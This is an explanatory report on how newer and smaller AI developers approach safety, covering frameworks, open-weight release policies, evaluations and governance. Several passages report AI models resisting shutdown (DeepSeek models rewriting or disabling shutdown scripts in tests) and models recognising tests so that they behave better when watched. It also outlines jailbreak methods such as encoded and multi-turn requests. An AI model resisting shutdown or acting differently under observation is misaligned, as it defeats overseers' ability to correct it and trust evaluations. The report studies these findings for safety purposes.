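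Two models can get the same test result but behave differently in real use if one recognises tests more often than the other. Suppose each misbehaves in 4 of 100 test runs, and neither ever misbehaves when it recognises a test. If the first recognises 80 of the runs, it misbehaves in 4 of the other 20, or 20%. If the second recognises only 20, it misbehaves in 4 of the other 80, or 5%. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, the first model could misbehave four times as often as the second.

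Tests can also err in the other direction, by overstating how often a model resists shutdown. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Concordia AI found signs that the model recognised the test in 80% of the shutdown runs without guardrails, yet the model rewrote the script in 40% of relevant cases. If both figures refer to the same runs, at least half of the rewriting happened when the model showed signs of recognising the test. It may have treated the situation as a story or a puzzle, in which case it might resist shutdown less often in real work. Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting these results.

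Whether a model recognises that it is being tested should matter least for tests of safeguards, because a request for help with a weapon looks much the same from a researcher or a criminal. It matters most for staged scenarios about shutdown or deception. Gray Swan's cheating test probably falls in between, since its tasks resemble ordinary work but a capable model might still notice that they are artificial. Keeping the scenarios private stops a model from memorising them, but not from recognising what kind of exercise they are.

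This problem probably inflates the leading developers' safety results most, because Neo Research found that more capable models recognised tests more often. Tests of dangerous abilities instead favour weak models, which pass them easily. Researchers also depend heavily on a model's written reasoning to tell whether it has recognised a test. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote that its scenario was likely fictional. Outsiders can read the full reasoning of an open-weight model, but many closed models show them only a summary. This makes test recognition harder to notice in those models, where it is probably most common.

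## How do new research labs with few or no products pursue safety?

Safe Superintelligence has released no model for outsiders to test, so the public has little to judge it by except its stated purpose and its founder's reputation. Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI have each released a model's weights, which anyone can examine. AMI Labs is pursuing a different kind of AI that it expects to be easier to control.

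### Safe Superintelligence and the case for selling nothing

Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. The company says it has "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It plans to improve its AI as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and it says having no ordinary products protects this work from short-term commercial pressure. Sutskever used "safe" to mean something closer to nuclear safety than to content moderation, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*.

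Sutskever explained the reasoning in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that companies that sell AI have to join a "rat race" and face difficult trade-offs, such as whether to spend another month on testing while a competitor wins their customers, but a lab without customers can wait until it is ready. He also argued that such a lab wastes less, because other companies use much of their computing to serve customers and many of their researchers to build product features. Patel replied that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. The $3 billion that Safe Superintelligence had raised by then would have covered six or seven months of that.

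A lab that sells nothing avoids pressure from customers but not from investors. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that some investors were thought to be pushing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. One investor had predicted a launch within days, but it didn't happen. Sutskever also told Patel that he had turned down Meta's offer to buy the lab, though a co-founder then left for Meta. The lab has stayed independent so far, but this seems to depend heavily on Sutskever continuing to say no.

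Patel's main objection was that engineers rarely make things safe just by thinking about them. Aeroplanes crash less often than they used to, and the Linux operating system has fewer obvious bugs, largely because people used them and fixed the failures they found. Sutskever accepted part of this. Asked whether the lab still planned to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever said "maybe", and explained that the plan could change because the research might take a long time and because there is value in powerful AI being out in the world. Sutskever had also come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, because most people, including most AI researchers, can't imagine very powerful AI until they see it.

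Sutskever added that even a lab going straight to superintelligence would release it gradually, so the only question is what it releases first. That choice matters a lot because if the first release is already far more capable than anything else available, a slow rollout gives the public much less time to adapt than a series of weaker models would. Sutskever also imagines a system like a brilliant 15-year-old, which knows little at first and learns each job after deployment. No test before release could cover everything it might learn later, so the lab would need to monitor it in use and step in when something went wrong. Companies with products get far more practice at both.

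The lab's technical approach to safety centres on generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to unfamiliar situations. People do this far more reliably than current AI systems. Sutskever suspects that many alignment problems are failures to generalise, in which a system learns human values but doesn't reliably apply them in new situations. He suggested aiming for AI that cares about all sentient life. Patel pointed out that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, so this goal might not keep humans in control. Sutskever agreed that it might not be the best goal, and said that capping the power of the strongest systems would help, though he didn't know how to do it.

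### What outsiders can check

Safe Superintelligence released no model, product, paper or demonstration in the 29 months from its founding to November 26, 2026, according to FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026). FutureSearch estimates a 40% chance that it will have released nothing by the end of 2028. Even investors know little about the research, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder. The lab promises that safety will stay ahead of capability, but its founding statement doesn't explain how it would measure whether safety is ahead or what it would do if safety fell behind.

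The lab has a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. If it has found a much better way to train AI, publishing the method could help less careful developers. But the lab could publish who has the authority to stop a training run, or how many people work on security, without revealing any science.

Safe Superintelligence has also shown that it can share its closely guarded research when it wants to. NVIDIA (2026) announced in July that it had invested in the lab after getting "rare access" to this research, in a deal that will increase the lab's computing power about tenfold. The lab could give a safety evaluator similar access under a confidentiality agreement and let the evaluator publish a short conclusion. The joint announcement does not mention such a review.

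### Thinking Machines Lab and the release of Inkling

Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. The lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes tests of Inkling and a smaller version. The lab's own staff tested for dangerous knowledge and ordinary misuse, and checked whether the models behaved consistently across text, images and audio in 17 languages. Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. By comparison, OpenAI listed five outside testers for GPT-5.5.

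The last test was the most useful for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it to stop refusing requests. The lab retrained Inkling this way and measured what the resulting versions could do. It found that they gave no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open-weight models already give, and therefore concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

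Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) includes results from FORTRESS, a benchmark that measures how well a model resists harmful requests and whether it still answers similar harmless ones. Higher scores are better on both parts.

| Model | Resists harmful requests | Answers harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.0% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% |
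| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.2% | 98.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.1% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% |

Inkling, an open-weight model from a lab founded in 2025, handled harmful requests better than every other open-weight model in the comparison, and better than one of Google's closed models. These are the developer's own figures, but anyone can download the weights and repeat the test. Outsiders can't check the more important claim, about dangerous abilities, against the lab's own results, because neither document gives scores for the biological, chemical or cyber tests. Willison (2026) noted in *Inkling*, a post on a software developer's blog, that the model card was much shorter than usual for an American AI lab.

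The lab also admits that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests disguised as role-play. It recommends that companies using the model add their own filters, such as Meta's Llama Guard. This is sensible advice for a bank building a chatbot, but it won't stop a criminal from running a private copy without filters.

Comparing Inkling with existing open-weight models works only while Thinking Machines is behind the frontier. The lab says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to it, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the lab is already training more powerful successors.

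For those models, the lab proposes to widen access in stages. A small group would use the model first, then the public under monitoring. Next, customers could retrain it through Tinker, the lab's customisation service, which runs on computers the lab controls, so the lab can watch for misuse and cut people off. The lab would release the weights last, and only if the evidence supported it. Inkling skipped most of these stages, since its weights were available for download when it launched on Tinker. The lab hasn't yet decided what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, or what should make it stop. It says it will publish those details later.

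Thinking Machines is also interested in removing dangerous information from training data. A model learns much of what it knows about handling pathogens from particular documents, and early research by other groups suggests that leaving those documents out makes it worse at dangerous tasks without harming its other abilities. This would especially suit open-weight labs, because retraining a model to stop refusing doesn't give it knowledge it never had. But a capable model might work out the missing facts, or a user could supply them, and the lab calls this an open research question.

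### Reflection AI and AMI Labs

Reflection AI argues that open models make AI safer by letting independent researchers find risks, develop protections and hold developers to account. It also says it is investing in pre-release evaluations and security research. But Reflection can't fix copies people have already downloaded, so it would have to give some researchers the model before everyone else to get the full benefit of outside scrutiny.

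A month's delay could cost Reflection a lot because of its monthly bill for computing, even if the chips are busy training the next model. Its first model, Beam 1.0, was well behind the best open-weight models when it came out in October, which limits how much harm its release could do. Deciding whether to release the next one may be harder. FutureSearch reports that Reflection confirmed in November that it was already training a larger open-weight model.

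AMI Labs presents its approach as more controllable because of how the system chooses what to do. Training makes a language model likely to refuse a dangerous request, but a clever prompt can make refusal less likely. Yann LeCun, AMI's founder, has long argued for systems built around a world model, which predicts the results of each possible action. Such a system would choose the action whose predicted results best met the objectives its designers had written, while staying within limits they had set.

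In principle, this makes the limits easier to inspect and harder to bypass through prompting. But they would work only as well as the system's predictions. If a robot didn't predict that a shelf would fall on someone, a rule against hurting people wouldn't stop it from moving the shelf. Designers would also have to turn "don't hurt people" into something a computer can calculate, which is a long-standing problem in AI safety. Many existing safety tests wouldn't help show whether the limits work, because they measure how chatbots answer questions. AMI will probably have to develop new tests along with its new systems.

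### Magic's early policy

Magic, a small company building AI for programmers, published an "AGI Readiness Policy" in 2024. The policy deferred expensive safety tests until a Magic model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The company would then have to develop a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations before releasing the model. According to METR, these would cover cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and survive independently, and possibly biological weapons.

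The policy was fairly thorough for such a small company. It contained seven of the nine elements METR looks for, more than xAI's or Nvidia's. It lacked the other two, a condition for halting a release and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Its biological threshold was also high. A model would reach it by enabling a non-expert to make a viable pandemic agent, or an expert to create a new biological threat, whereas Anthropic's threshold requires only significant help.

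A trigger like this makes sense for a company with few staff, because programmers already run coding tests to measure their model's quality. However, coding ability is only a rough guide to a model's knowledge of biology. The trigger also meant that Magic would have to start building its safety tests just as it had a competitive model to sell, when delay would be most costly. It is unclear whether any Magic model ever reached the trigger, or what has happened to the company since.

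### What a lab of about a hundred people can do

A small lab can borrow much from others' safety work. METR (2025) has put an example safety framework in the public domain, with sample wording and blanks to fill in, so a lab could have a reasonable first draft within days. Thinking Machines hired outside testers and followed OpenAI's method of retraining a model to reveal its worst-case abilities. Through public contests, thousands of people can attack a model even if its developer has no customers.

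Labs can also train on data generated by other companies' models. Thinking Machines did this in the last phase of Inkling's training, using open models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Axios. This saves money but risks copying the other model's faults. Inkling resisted far more harmful requests than Kimi K2.5 on FORTRESS, so it doesn't seem to have copied Kimi's weaker refusals, but it could have copied subtler faults that FORTRESS doesn't measure.

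A lab that borrows a safety framework or relies on outside testers still needs its own experts. METR's example framework has a section on qualified evaluation teams, but the lab has to hire them. If an outside tester reports that a model gave worrying answers about a virus, someone at the lab has to understand the report, decide whether the tester asked the right questions and persuade colleagues to delay the launch. Two or three specialists could probably do this for one model a year, but they would struggle if the lab released a new model every month.

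Security is harder for a small team. Keeping one person on watch around the clock, or 168 hours a week, takes at least five people, allowing for holidays and illness. Five people would be a tenth of the staff at Safe Superintelligence, which has about 50 employees according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), but only about 0.1% of the staff at Anthropic. And one person on watch wouldn't stop a foreign intelligence service, which might bribe an employee or tamper with equipment. A small lab has fewer employees who could be bribed, and it can rent computing from a company with a large security team, but it then also depends on that company's staff.

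Theft matters most for a lab that keeps its models private. Someone who steals a model from Reflection before release gets it a little early, while someone who steals one from Safe Superintelligence might get a system the lab never intended to release. If Safe Superintelligence succeeds, its team of about 50 could have to protect one of the most valuable secrets in the world.

New labs also lack experience of things going wrong. Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its filters, despite having far more staff and years of practice. A lab that has never run a public service has had no chance to make such mistakes while its models are still fairly harmless. It could rehearse by letting a few hundred outsiders use an early model, planting fake attacks and timing how long its staff take to notice them.

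### When a lab needs a safety framework

Of the labs discussed here, only Magic was among the twelve companies METR listed in December 2025. Some of the others were only months old, and a lab with no model has nothing to test. A framework written that early could also be mostly guesswork, since tests go out of date quickly and nobody yet knows what the lab's models will be good at.

But waiting until the first product launch is too late. An open-weight lab must decide before release what result would make it keep the weights private, because it can't take them back afterwards. For a lab like Safe Superintelligence, a rule that applied only at release might not take effect for years, even if its staff were already using a very powerful system to do research. The lab also plans a tenfold increase in computing power. A single training run on that scale could take it from a model that needs no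 special protection to one that does, so it would need to test during training as well as at the end.

A new lab would probably do best to write its framework in two parts. At its founding, it can decide who can stop a training run or a release, and choose a trigger that is cheap to check, like Magic's. These decisions cost almost nothing and are easier to make before anyone's bonus or the next funding round depends on them. The detailed tests and security measures can wait until the lab plans a training run that might match the best models available for download. They should be ready before that run starts, because hiring biologists and security staff could easily take longer than training the model.

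## How do smaller developers with competitive models pursue safety?

DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Mistral and MiniMax (a Shanghai start-up that makes language and video models) compete with far less money than the leaders. Unlike most new research labs, they have many users and release models often, so they face safety decisions several times a year. DeepSeek has the most detailed safety policy of the five, though it is only days old. The others rely mostly on training their models to refuse harmful requests, on national rules, and on tests or standards that somebody else developed.

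### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek took two years to turn a general promise into a policy. In December 2024 it and sixteen other Chinese companies signed commitments to look for severe dangers by attacking their own models, to be open about what the models could do, and to set up internal safety bodies, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A year later DeepSeek released V3.2, a model close to the best American ones, apparently without any prior safety testing, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on December 3, 2026.

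The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), manipulation means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or a few people who make very important decisions. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. 赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that this includes models copying themselves, seeking power, resisting changes to their goals or building other AI systems.

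In each risk area, DeepSeek's staff ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk enough. The company distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. This distinction makes sense for an online service, but a model's abilities matter more once its weights are public, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it to change its tendencies.

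DeepSeek offers its models through its website and programming interface, and as downloadable weights, mostly under a licence that allows almost any use. Each channel needs its own approval. Before publishing weights, staff must turn off the service's filters and test the model again in all four areas. The model tested this way is closer to what a downloader gets, but the test covers the worst case only if staff also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling.

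Staff then compare the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, and use the results to place it in one of three tiers for each risk area.

| Tier | Ability in that risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary assessment, including the test without filters |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Also a red-line analysis, strict protections, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
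| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Also a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek considers intolerable. To judge how close a model is to a red line, staff consider where people will run it, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. A model that writes working attack code might be a safe distance from the red line on DeepSeek's own servers, where staff can watch for abuse, but too close on a criminal's computer. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that staff must also record the likelihood and severity of each harm, how uncertain they are, how much risk the model adds by itself, and how much it adds to the risk that has already built up.

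DeepSeek's committee for approving L2 and L3 weights has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). If each team supplied one member, security would have one seat in seven, and the model, product and operations teams would together have three. The committee may invite outside experts, but no outside body has to agree to a release. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek also requires its safety evaluators to be independent of the teams that manage releases. This could be difficult in such a small company.

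Under DeepSeek's policy, every general-purpose model is supposed to come with a model card that confirms the assessment, summarises the results and gives the reasons for release. If DeepSeek does this consistently, it will be a major improvement on its past disclosure. But the policy relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits. DeepSeek also doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of a safety margin, so readers could learn that the company considered the margin big enough without learning how big it was.

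By December 4, the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, according to 观察者网, although users had saved copies. DeepSeek may have been correcting the file or reconsidering the policy. Until it republishes the policy, outsiders can't be sure which version applies.

### A model that passes for hosting but not for download

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that is unusually good at hacking. In a set of simulated break-ins, the best open-weight model succeeds 40% of the time, the best closed model 70% and DeepSeek's new model 72%. In the other three risk areas, the new model is weaker than the best open-weight one. (These scores are invented, since the policy has no numerical thresholds.)

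In April 2026, a US government centre found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. DeepSeek's new model might be equally far behind on average and still lead in hacking, which an overall ranking could hide. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek rates each ability separately instead. The new model is therefore rated L3 for cyberattacks and L1 for everything else.

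DeepSeek's staff first test the version they plan to host. With the filters on, the model completes only 3% of the break-ins, and the company can close the account of anyone who keeps trying. The staff judge the remaining risk acceptable and approve the online service.

They then test the model without filters, and it again completes 72% of the break-ins. A criminal group could run hundreds of copies with nobody watching. The red-line analysis shows no safety margin, so DeepSeek can't publish the weights.

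DeepSeek could then pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Removing the ability to find security flaws would be hard, because it would also make the model less useful to the people who fix them.

### Thresholds that rise as rivals improve

If another company published an open-weight model that succeeded in 75% of the same break-ins, DeepSeek's unchanged model would no longer be as good at hacking as the best open-weight model. If DeepSeek assessed its model again, it would be L1, and DeepSeek could publish the weights without a red-line analysis or a committee vote.

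The arguments for and against this are much the same as for the clauses about competitors in American frameworks. Withholding the weaker model may protect very few people, but publishing it could still add risk if it is cheaper to run or better in Chinese. DeepSeek's staff are supposed to estimate how much each release adds to the accumulated risk, and the company can refuse to publish any model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. These rules help only if staff closely examine L1 models, which face the lightest requirements under the policy.

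The threshold for L3 rises too. Suppose the best closed model scores 60 on some measure of dangerous ability, and that scores rise by 14 points a year, as they have on Epoch AI's general index. If DeepSeek reaches 60 eight months later, the leader will be at about 69, so DeepSeek's model will be L2. The same model would have been L3 eight months earlier. A developer that stayed eight months behind might never produce an L3 model, however dangerous its models became. It would still have to do the red-line analysis, but the explicit ban on publishing weights without a safety margin applies only to L3.

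The red lines are the main protection against this drift because they don't depend on what rivals release. DeepSeek took them from version 2.0 of a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the laboratory's researchers have assessed the severe risks of recent models, so DeepSeek can draw on some practical experience. It could fix much of the weakness by doing a red-line analysis on any model that comes near a red line, whatever the model's tier.

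Comparing models is practical for a small company because staff can run the same tests on three models and see which does best, whereas a fixed threshold requires experts to decide how much ability is too much. Comparison can also err toward caution. DeepSeek can usually test closed models only with their filters on, so it may underestimate them and put its own models in L3 sooner. But if its staff fail to draw out everything their own model can do, they may put it in L3 later.

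### Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax

Z.ai is the most open about safety of the Chinese start-ups. It answered the AI Safety Index survey, even though this meant admitting that it had commissioned no outside tests. Z.ai signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and MiniMax joined later, but Moonshot didn't sign. By signing, Z.ai and MiniMax promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but neither was among the twelve companies that METR listed in December 2025 as having published one.

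The technical reports these companies publish with their models give a better idea of their routine work. In 2025, Z.ai's report on GLM-4.5 included results from SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as ethics, privacy, physical health and illegal activity. The model did worst on unfairness and bias. A test like this is cheap and easy to repeat, but it mainly checks whether a model can recognise the safest answer. A model might choose correctly and still write something dangerous when a user makes a persuasive request.

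In its 2025 report on Kimi K2, Moonshot used a more realistic test. Its staff attacked the model with Promptfoo, an open-source tool that generates harmful requests and disguises them. Some attacks encoded the request as a string of characters, while others began with innocent questions and became more harmful over several turns. Moonshot compared the results with those of its open-weight competitors, DeepSeek and Qwen, but not with those of the leading American models.

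MiniMax's January 2025 report on MiniMax-01 addresses safety mainly through training. The company rewarded the model for answers that were correct, truthful, helpful and harmless. It based its rules for harmlessness on constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, in which a model learns partly from judgements that another model makes using a written list of principles, so the developer doesn't have to pay people to judge every answer.

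All three companies tried to make their models refuse ordinary harmful requests. None of these reports contains a dangerous-capability evaluation, which is a serious omission for an open-weight model.

Moonshot released Kimi K2's weights on the condition that companies with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, display the model's name in their products. The condition brings Moonshot publicity but does nothing to prevent misuse.

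Z.ai and MiniMax both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, which requires them to tell investors about serious business risks. This probably encourages them to disclose more about copyright lawsuits and American export controls than about biological weapons, because a company is more likely to lose money from lawsuits and export controls in the next year.

These developers also have less secure incomes than the American leaders. Stanford HAI found it still uncertain whether Chinese companies could build lasting businesses on open-weight models, and said the government might stop supporting such models. This makes a specialist biology team hard to justify, especially if customers don't ask for one.

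### Mistral and the case for customer control

Mistral signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. But like Z.ai and MiniMax, it was missing from METR's December 2025 list of companies with published safety frameworks. The European code lets a developer send its framework to regulators without publishing all of it, so Mistral may have one that the public can't read.

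Mistral has published some useful material on narrower subjects. In November 2024 it released a moderation service that sorts text into nine categories, including threats, self-harm, and dangerous or criminal content. In July 2025 it published a detailed study, prepared with help from outside consultants, of one of its large models' carbon emissions and use of water and materials. The company can evidently pay for careful assessments and publish them, but by June 2026 it had published almost nothing comparable on severe risks.

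One reason may be that Mistral's leaders don't take the most extreme risks very seriously. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the New York Times in April 2024 that talk of artificial general intelligence was about "creating God", and that as an atheist he didn't believe in it. In 2025 he told The Times of London that he was more worried about people losing skills by depending on AI. Someone with these views could still test carefully whether models help people carry out cyberattacks or develop pathogens, since neither danger requires artificial general intelligence, but would have less reason to spend money on preventing loss of control over AI.

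The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Europe leads in AI regulation, yet its leading developer ranks last. Because the index relies heavily on published documents, the ranking is stronger evidence of poor disclosure than of careless testing.

Mistral bases its own case on openness and customer control. A bank or government that runs a Mistral model on its own computers doesn't have to send confidential data to an American company. It can test the exact version it uses, add its own rules and keep that version for years. No provider can change the model or cut off access during a political dispute. Outside researchers can also study the weights without asking permission.

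These safety benefits go mainly to the customer. A hospital has good reasons to test whether its chatbot gives bad medical advice, but little reason to test whether the same model could help a stranger build a weapon. A criminal who downloads the model gets the same control over it as the hospital. Relying on customers can also waste effort. If 500 customers each spend a week on the same basic tests, they use almost ten years of work in total, when Mistral could have run the tests once in a week and shared the results with all of them.

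Mistral has kept some of its stronger models private, including Medium 3 when it came out in May 2025. It can monitor these models when it hosts them, much as OpenAI does, and it could publish test results for them without giving up any of its principles. Its commitment to openness therefore doesn't explain the lack of information about them.

### Cohere, Naver and G42

Cohere, Naver and G42 are on METR's list of companies with published safety policies, though they are further from the frontier than DeepSeek or Moonshot. Only Cohere is a typical small developer. Naver and G42 had money and legal staff before they had strong models. Naver runs South Korea's largest search engine, and G42 is an Emirati technology group with state-linked investors and $1.5 billion from Microsoft.

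Cohere sells mostly to businesses, and its framework focuses on harms that could affect them. Cohere argues that a model's risk depends heavily on where a customer uses it. This approach costs little and suits a company that knows its customers. It suits the models whose weights Cohere publishes for research less well, because Cohere can't know who will run them.

Naver's framework, published in June 2024, covers loss of control and misuse. The company promised to assess its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold. The fixed schedule is useful because it doesn't depend on someone noticing a dangerous ability. The sixfold rule is much harder to apply, because a model that answers 20% of exam questions correctly can't improve to 120%. Naver would have to choose another measure, and that choice would determine when an early assessment was due.

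G42's framework is closest to those of the American leaders. It sets thresholds for biological and cyber risks, with four levels of protection for deployed models and four for the security of their weights. G42 wrote it with advice from METR and SaferAI. It is one of the most complete frameworks on paper, though G42 is best known for Jais, an Arabic and English model that was never near the frontier. G42 has probably had few chances to use its strictest levels, so nobody knows how well they would work under commercial pressure.

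### What the usual methods cost and miss

Following national rules is the least optional of these methods. In China, a developer has to prepare banks of test questions, file documents with regulators and label AI-generated content. DeepSeek also publishes an explanation of how it trains its models, and says this protects users' right to know what they are using. Companies have to pay for most of this to operate legally, so treating it as a safety programme adds almost no cost. But rules about illegal content, privacy and labelling don't cover most of the severe risks.

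The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that regulators, laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, contributed to China's voluntary national AI safety framework. Start-ups can use the framework for free, but it may not suit their needs if mostly large companies have enough staff to help draft it.

Copying a leader's framework takes lawyers and researchers a few weeks. DeepSeek borrowed red lines and G42 borrowed levels of protection, so neither had to start from nothing. But a small developer may copy promises without having the people to carry them out, or copy rules that don't fit its business. Anthropic can promise better filters when a model becomes dangerous, whereas an open-weight developer needs protections that still work after the model is downloaded. DeepSeek noticed this difference and tells its staff to prefer such protections, though few exist. Stelling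 and colleagues also found large gaps in even the best frameworks, so a perfect copy would have them too.

Outside testers cost more, but far less than a permanent team with the same range of skills. Their results can come too late, however. Concordia AI published its report on DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 on November 25, about fifteen weeks after the date in the model's name. By then the findings could improve only the next model and the filters on DeepSeek's own service. The policy's test without filters should help if DeepSeek finishes it before release.

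Some outside testing costs the developer nothing. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October through the public interface and without funding. AsiaOne reports that after a warning of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. DeepSeek's customers could use this result immediately by adding one sentence to their instructions. With free testing, though, the testers choose which models to study. They will probably pick popular ones, so a less popular model with equally dangerous abilities may get no attention.

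Delaying the weights may be the most expensive method. Open-weight developers attract users by letting them run and adapt the latest model, and those users could switch to a competitor within days. 观察者网 reports that DeepSeek's policy immediately made some developers worry that it would stop publishing weights. But a delay can also make money, because anyone who wants the newest model has to pay for the hosted version. A developer might therefore describe a commercial decision as a safety measure, and outsiders would need its test results to tell the difference.

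The value of delaying a release depends on what people do with the time. If DeepSeek gave security teams two months' early access to a model that finds software flaws, they might be able to fix many of the flaws before criminals could download the model. Two months would achieve much less against a model that helps people make pathogens, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes far longer. Someone could also steal the weights from the company's servers during the delay.

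Alibaba and Tencent have instead announced that they will reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks before publishing the weights. This safeguard applies to every downloaded copy, at least until someone retrains the model to recover the lost skills. It also makes the models less helpful to honest users, who could use the same skills to find flaws in their own software.

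## What happens to safety commitments as a lab grows?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each began with a few dozen people or fewer, and their founders cited the dangers of advanced AI among their reasons for starting. All three soon needed more money than they could raise on their original terms, and they gave up some independence to get it. Over time, they also attached more conditions to their promises to stop if AI became too dangerous. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed powerful models for safety reasons in the autumn of 2026, when they were larger than ever.

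### DeepMind's bargain with Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The next year, Legg told an interviewer that AI was the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. When Google bought the company in January 2014, for a reported £400 million, the founders insisted on an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology. Google never revealed who sat on the board. In 2019 The Economist's magazine 1843 reported that a separate agreement gave the board control of any human-level general AI DeepMind might build.

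DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. One of their ideas was a legal structure like the ones non-profits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that a council made up mostly of Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

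DeepMind had little to bargain with by then. It had lost £477 million in 2019 and depended on Google for revenue and computing. In 2014 the founders could have sold to someone else, so Google had a reason to accept their conditions. After the sale, their main leverage was the threat to resign.

Google tightened its control of DeepMind after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Five months later it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, under Hassabis. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also banned military uses and then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

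### OpenAI from non-profit to public benefit corporation

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and others launched OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, so that it could work for humanity's benefit without needing to make money. Donors pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI received only about $130 million. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any careful developer with similar values that came close to building human-level general AI first.

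OpenAI, founded as a non-profit, created a subsidiary in 2019 that could take investors' money but capped their profits, at 100 times the investment for the earliest backers. The non-profit's board kept control and had no duty to maximise investors' returns. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. It had the legal right to do so, but too little support among employees to make the decision last. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many employees had a financial stake in the outcome, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

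Investors pressed for a more conventional structure. In March 2025 SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI proposed that the non-profit give up control, then dropped the idea after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, with no cap on investors' profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to choose the company's directors.

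OpenAI also changed its stated mission. Its tax filing for 2023 gave the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", free from any need to generate a financial return. The filing for 2024 left out "safely" and the part about financial return.

### Anthropic from its founding to the stock market

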